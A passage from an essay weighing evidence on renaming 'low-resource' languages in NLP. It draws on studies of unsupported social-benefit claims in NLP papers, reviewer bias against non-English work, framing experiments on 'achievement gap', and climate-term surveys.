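Moral language can also mislead readers if it makes them expect benefits that nobody has demonstrated. In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026) examined the abstracts and introductions of 100 papers on multilingual NLP and languages with little data. Two of the researchers labelled each paper's goals, how it proposed to reach them, and the evidence it offered. A paper could have several goals. Serving a community was a goal in 55% of the papers, reducing inequality in 48%, and advancing knowledge in 98%.

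They found that 42% of the papers relied on weak support, such as anecdotes, warnings of a threat, citations of the researchers' own work, or broad promises with little connection to what the researchers had built. In 11%, the researchers claimed without support that their work would help with decolonisation or rescue a language. In 14%, they presented a tool as the answer to a social or political problem without showing how it would help. When papers gave evidence that their plans would work, they usually cited earlier NLP papers (76 cases) and rarely other scientific articles or polls (nine).

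Ousidhoum and colleagues also found that 85% of the papers explicitly described how the technical work would lead to a defined benefit. A paper could meet that standard without evidence that the benefit would follow, so the finding doesn't necessarily contradict the criticism. For example, a team might explain that a translation system will help farmers read weather warnings without checking whether the farmers can read.

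To see whether such promises are specific to this field, the paper paired ten papers on multilingual NLP or languages with little data with ten on English or Chinese that tackled the same tasks. The first group more often promised disaster relief, help with illiteracy or less ethnic tension, even when the main product was a benchmark for a single task. The second group mostly promised better performance or more robust tests. The comparison covers only ten pairs, and the paper gives no counts for it. The promises were even less well supported in 17 promotional articles from institutions and projects.

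Their paper opens with a parody in which English is the neglected language and a benchmark brings it "linguistic justice". They suggest that writers ask themselves whether they would make the same claim about a language with plenty of data and, if not, what justifies the difference. This is a good test, because a benchmark for recognising names is no more likely to reduce ethnic tension in Nigeria than in Belgium.

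The percentages probably overstate how common such claims are across the field. Ousidhoum and colleagues chose well-known papers, followed citations, and searched for words including "revival" and "decolonization", which would turn up papers with ambitious social goals. They mostly read no further than the introductions, where researchers tend to make their biggest claims, and they did not interview the researchers.

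They also question whether joining a large community project leads to a research career. The number of papers with more than 15 authors in the ACL's archive rose from 9 in 2019 to 135 in 2025, and first-time authors of such papers had almost no chance of publishing there again. But the count includes large teams of every kind, not only community projects, and anyone who first published in 2025 has hardly had time to write a second paper.

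The study is about promised benefits, so it does not show that a new name would make researchers exaggerate more. But many of these papers already made claims about injustice while using the label "low-resource", so the old name had not kept researchers from discussing it. A name such as "architecturally excluded" would add a claim of exclusion to papers whose authors had not investigated it.

### Pressure from reviewers

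Researchers may promise so much partly because reviewers are harder to satisfy when a paper isn't about English. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) looked for reviews that judged a paper by the language it studied instead of its merits. They compared each criticism with what the paper claimed. Asking for tests in Japanese is fair if a paper claims its method works for many languages, but not if the paper is explicitly about Korean.

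Barkhordar and colleagues tested six language models on 529 review excerpts that NLP researchers had labelled by hand. They then used the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to classify bias in 15,645 reviews of papers from six conferences or reviewing rounds. Negative bias means dismissing work because of its language, and positive bias means praising the choice of language without engaging with the work.

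| Languages studied | Reviews | With negative bias | With positive bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 43 (0.4%) | 2 (under 0.1%) |
| One other language | 676 | 71 (10.5%) | 31 (4.6%) |
| Several, with names given | 1,913 | 51 (2.7%) | 31 (1.6%) |
| Several, without names | 595 | 1 (0.2%) | 1 (0.2%) |

Some bias appeared in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single non-English language, compared with 0.4% for papers on English. The model makes mistakes, but they would have to be much more common in one group than the other to produce a gap this large. The true rates may be higher, because most public reviews are of accepted papers, and biased reviews may have contributed to the rejection of others.

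In 62% of the 73 hand-labelled negative cases, the reviewer demanded tests in more languages than the paper claimed to cover. In another 16%, the reviewer dismissed the work's impact, for instance because the language had too few speakers. The reviewer questioned the choice of language in 12% and wanted results in English in 9%.

A new name for languages with little data would not remove this bias, because reviewers also show it toward papers on languages with plenty of data. They did so in 10.5% of reviews of papers on Chinese and in seven of 36 reviews of papers on German. These reviewers seem to object to the absence of English, whatever the language is called.

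The positive bias gives authors a reason to use the label. One reviewer wrote that "more work in low-resource languages is always good". This fits the complaint in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* that the term can make a mediocre paper look better. If reviewers reward the choice of language, they could just as easily reward it under another name.

In the last row of the table, papers that were described as multilingual but named no languages attracted almost no bias, so authors may have a reason to be vague about which languages they study. But the model was given only the title, the abstract and the review, so it could have missed bias against languages named later in a paper.

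Ousidhoum and colleagues suggest that pressure from reviewers may help explain the exaggerated promises, but neither team tested this. ACL Rolling Review requires authors who resubmit a paper to summarise their changes. With the authors' permission, researchers could use these summaries to check whether authors add promises of social benefit after a reviewer has dismissed a language as unimportant.

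### Experiments with other labels

Nobody appears to have tested whether the term "low-resource" changes what people believe about a language or how much they would spend on it. The American phrase "racial achievement gap" is a close parallel. Critics say it directs attention to what Black students lack rather than to the unequal schooling they receive. Teach For America, which recruits teachers for poor areas, switched to "opportunity gap" before any experiment had tested the effect, according to Education Week (2019).

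Three experiments have since compared such phrases. *Replicating and Extending Effects of “Achievement Gap” Discourse* (Quinn and Desruisseaux, 2022) reports the first two, and *Experimental Effects of “Opportunity Gap” and “Achievement Gap” Frames* (Quinn, 2024) reports the third. The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, of replacing "achievement gap".

| New wording | Participants | Priority given to closing the gap | Other results |
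|---|---|---|---|
| "Inequality in educational outcomes" | More than 1,500 teachers | Up 0.11 | No change found in how teachers explained the gap |
| "Inequality in educational outcomes" | 500 adults online | Up 0.26 | Racial stereotyping down 0.19 |
| "Opportunity gap" | American adults online | Up 0.11 | Support for individual or cultural explanations down 0.10; no change found in stereotypes or policy preferences |

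An effect of 0.11 is small. It means that if half the people who read the old phrase gave the issue at least a certain priority, about 54% of those who read the new one would. The difference was larger in the second experiment, where 57% rated the issue a high or essential priority when it was called an "inequality", compared with 44% when it was an "achievement gap".

These results give the petitioners some support. The second experiment suggests that a phrase about a group's deficit can make people think worse of the group, which is close to what critics of "low-resource" fear. The evidence that a new name changes beliefs about causes is weaker. Swapping the phrase did not change the teachers' explanations. In the third experiment, explanations did change after people read a framing that emphasised opportunity, but the comparison group saw only statistics about achievement, so the effect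 may have come from more than the name.

Renaming languages may have less effect. "Achievement gap" describes how well people perform, whereas "low-resource" describes data. A grant officer who reads a whole proposal also has much more information than one phrase. "Achievement gap" had its largest effect on teachers who already associated white students with competence. Some grant officers may well have prejudices about African languages, but nobody has measured whether "low-resource" triggers them. None of the three experiments measured spending.

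The best name may also depend on who reads it. Another experiment, *Framing Effects and the Public's Attitudes toward Racial Equity in Education Policy*, found that people concerned with tax policy gave racial equity a higher priority when they read about its economic benefits, while people concerned with social justice responded more to equal opportunity. A phrase that appeals to a foundation could therefore have little effect on a finance ministry.

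Some new names do worse than the old ones. Researchers at the University of Southern California compared five climate terms in a survey of 5,137 Americans. USC Schaeffer's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* reports no evidence that "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice" increased people's sense of urgency or support for climate policies more than "climate change" and "global warming" did. "Climate justice" usually did worst, even among people with low incomes. Close to 90% of respondents knew the two older terms but only 33% recognised "climate justice", and the researchers think this unfamiliarity explains much of its poor result. The term "digitally occluded communicative systems" must be far less familiar than "climate justice".

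A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could give people the same funding proposal, changing only whether it calls the language "low-resource", "under-resourced" or "digitally marginalised", then ask why the language has little data and how much of a fixed budget it should get. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, they would need about 1,300 people for each wording. There are surely too few grant officers for a study of that size, but enough NLP researchers and members of the public.

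Existing programmes show only that the label doesn't prevent funding. DARPA funded LORELEI, whose full title includes "Low Resource Languages". The agency might have spent more or less under another title, but it funded the programme to meet a military need, which a different name would not have changed.

### Respect, and the costs of a new name

The argument from respect does not depend on these experiments. If Cherokee speakers find "low-resource" insulting, that is a good reason to avoid the term when writing to or about them, even if no funder changes a decision. But the petition is written on behalf of "researchers, educators, engineers, policymakers, and citizens", and a complaint from researchers does not show what most speakers think. Speakers may also dislike "digitally marginalised", or not care which term is used. A project on one language can often avoid the problem by naming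 the language.

Replacing the label across a whole field would make earlier work harder to find. Researchers use the term to search for papers, as McGiff and Nikolov did for their survey and Ousidhoum and colleagues did for their critique of the field's claims. A student who searched only for "annotation-limited environments" would miss nearly all of that literature. Authors could keep the old term as a keyword, but the petitioners want it removed from scientific publications altogether.

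A new term can also lose its meaning as more people use it. Enguehard's workshop included political and economic causes in its definition of "under-resourced", but people who used the term later left them out. "Digitally marginalised" could lose its meaning too if researchers adopted it for every language with a small corpus. It would still sound like an accusation, but readers could no longer tell whether the writer had evidence for one.

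Names that imply a cause can also lead people to choose the wrong remedy. If a Norwegian ministry read that Nynorsk suffered from "infrastructure-limited processing", it might pay for more keyboards and software, which would not change most Norwegians' preference for Bokmål.
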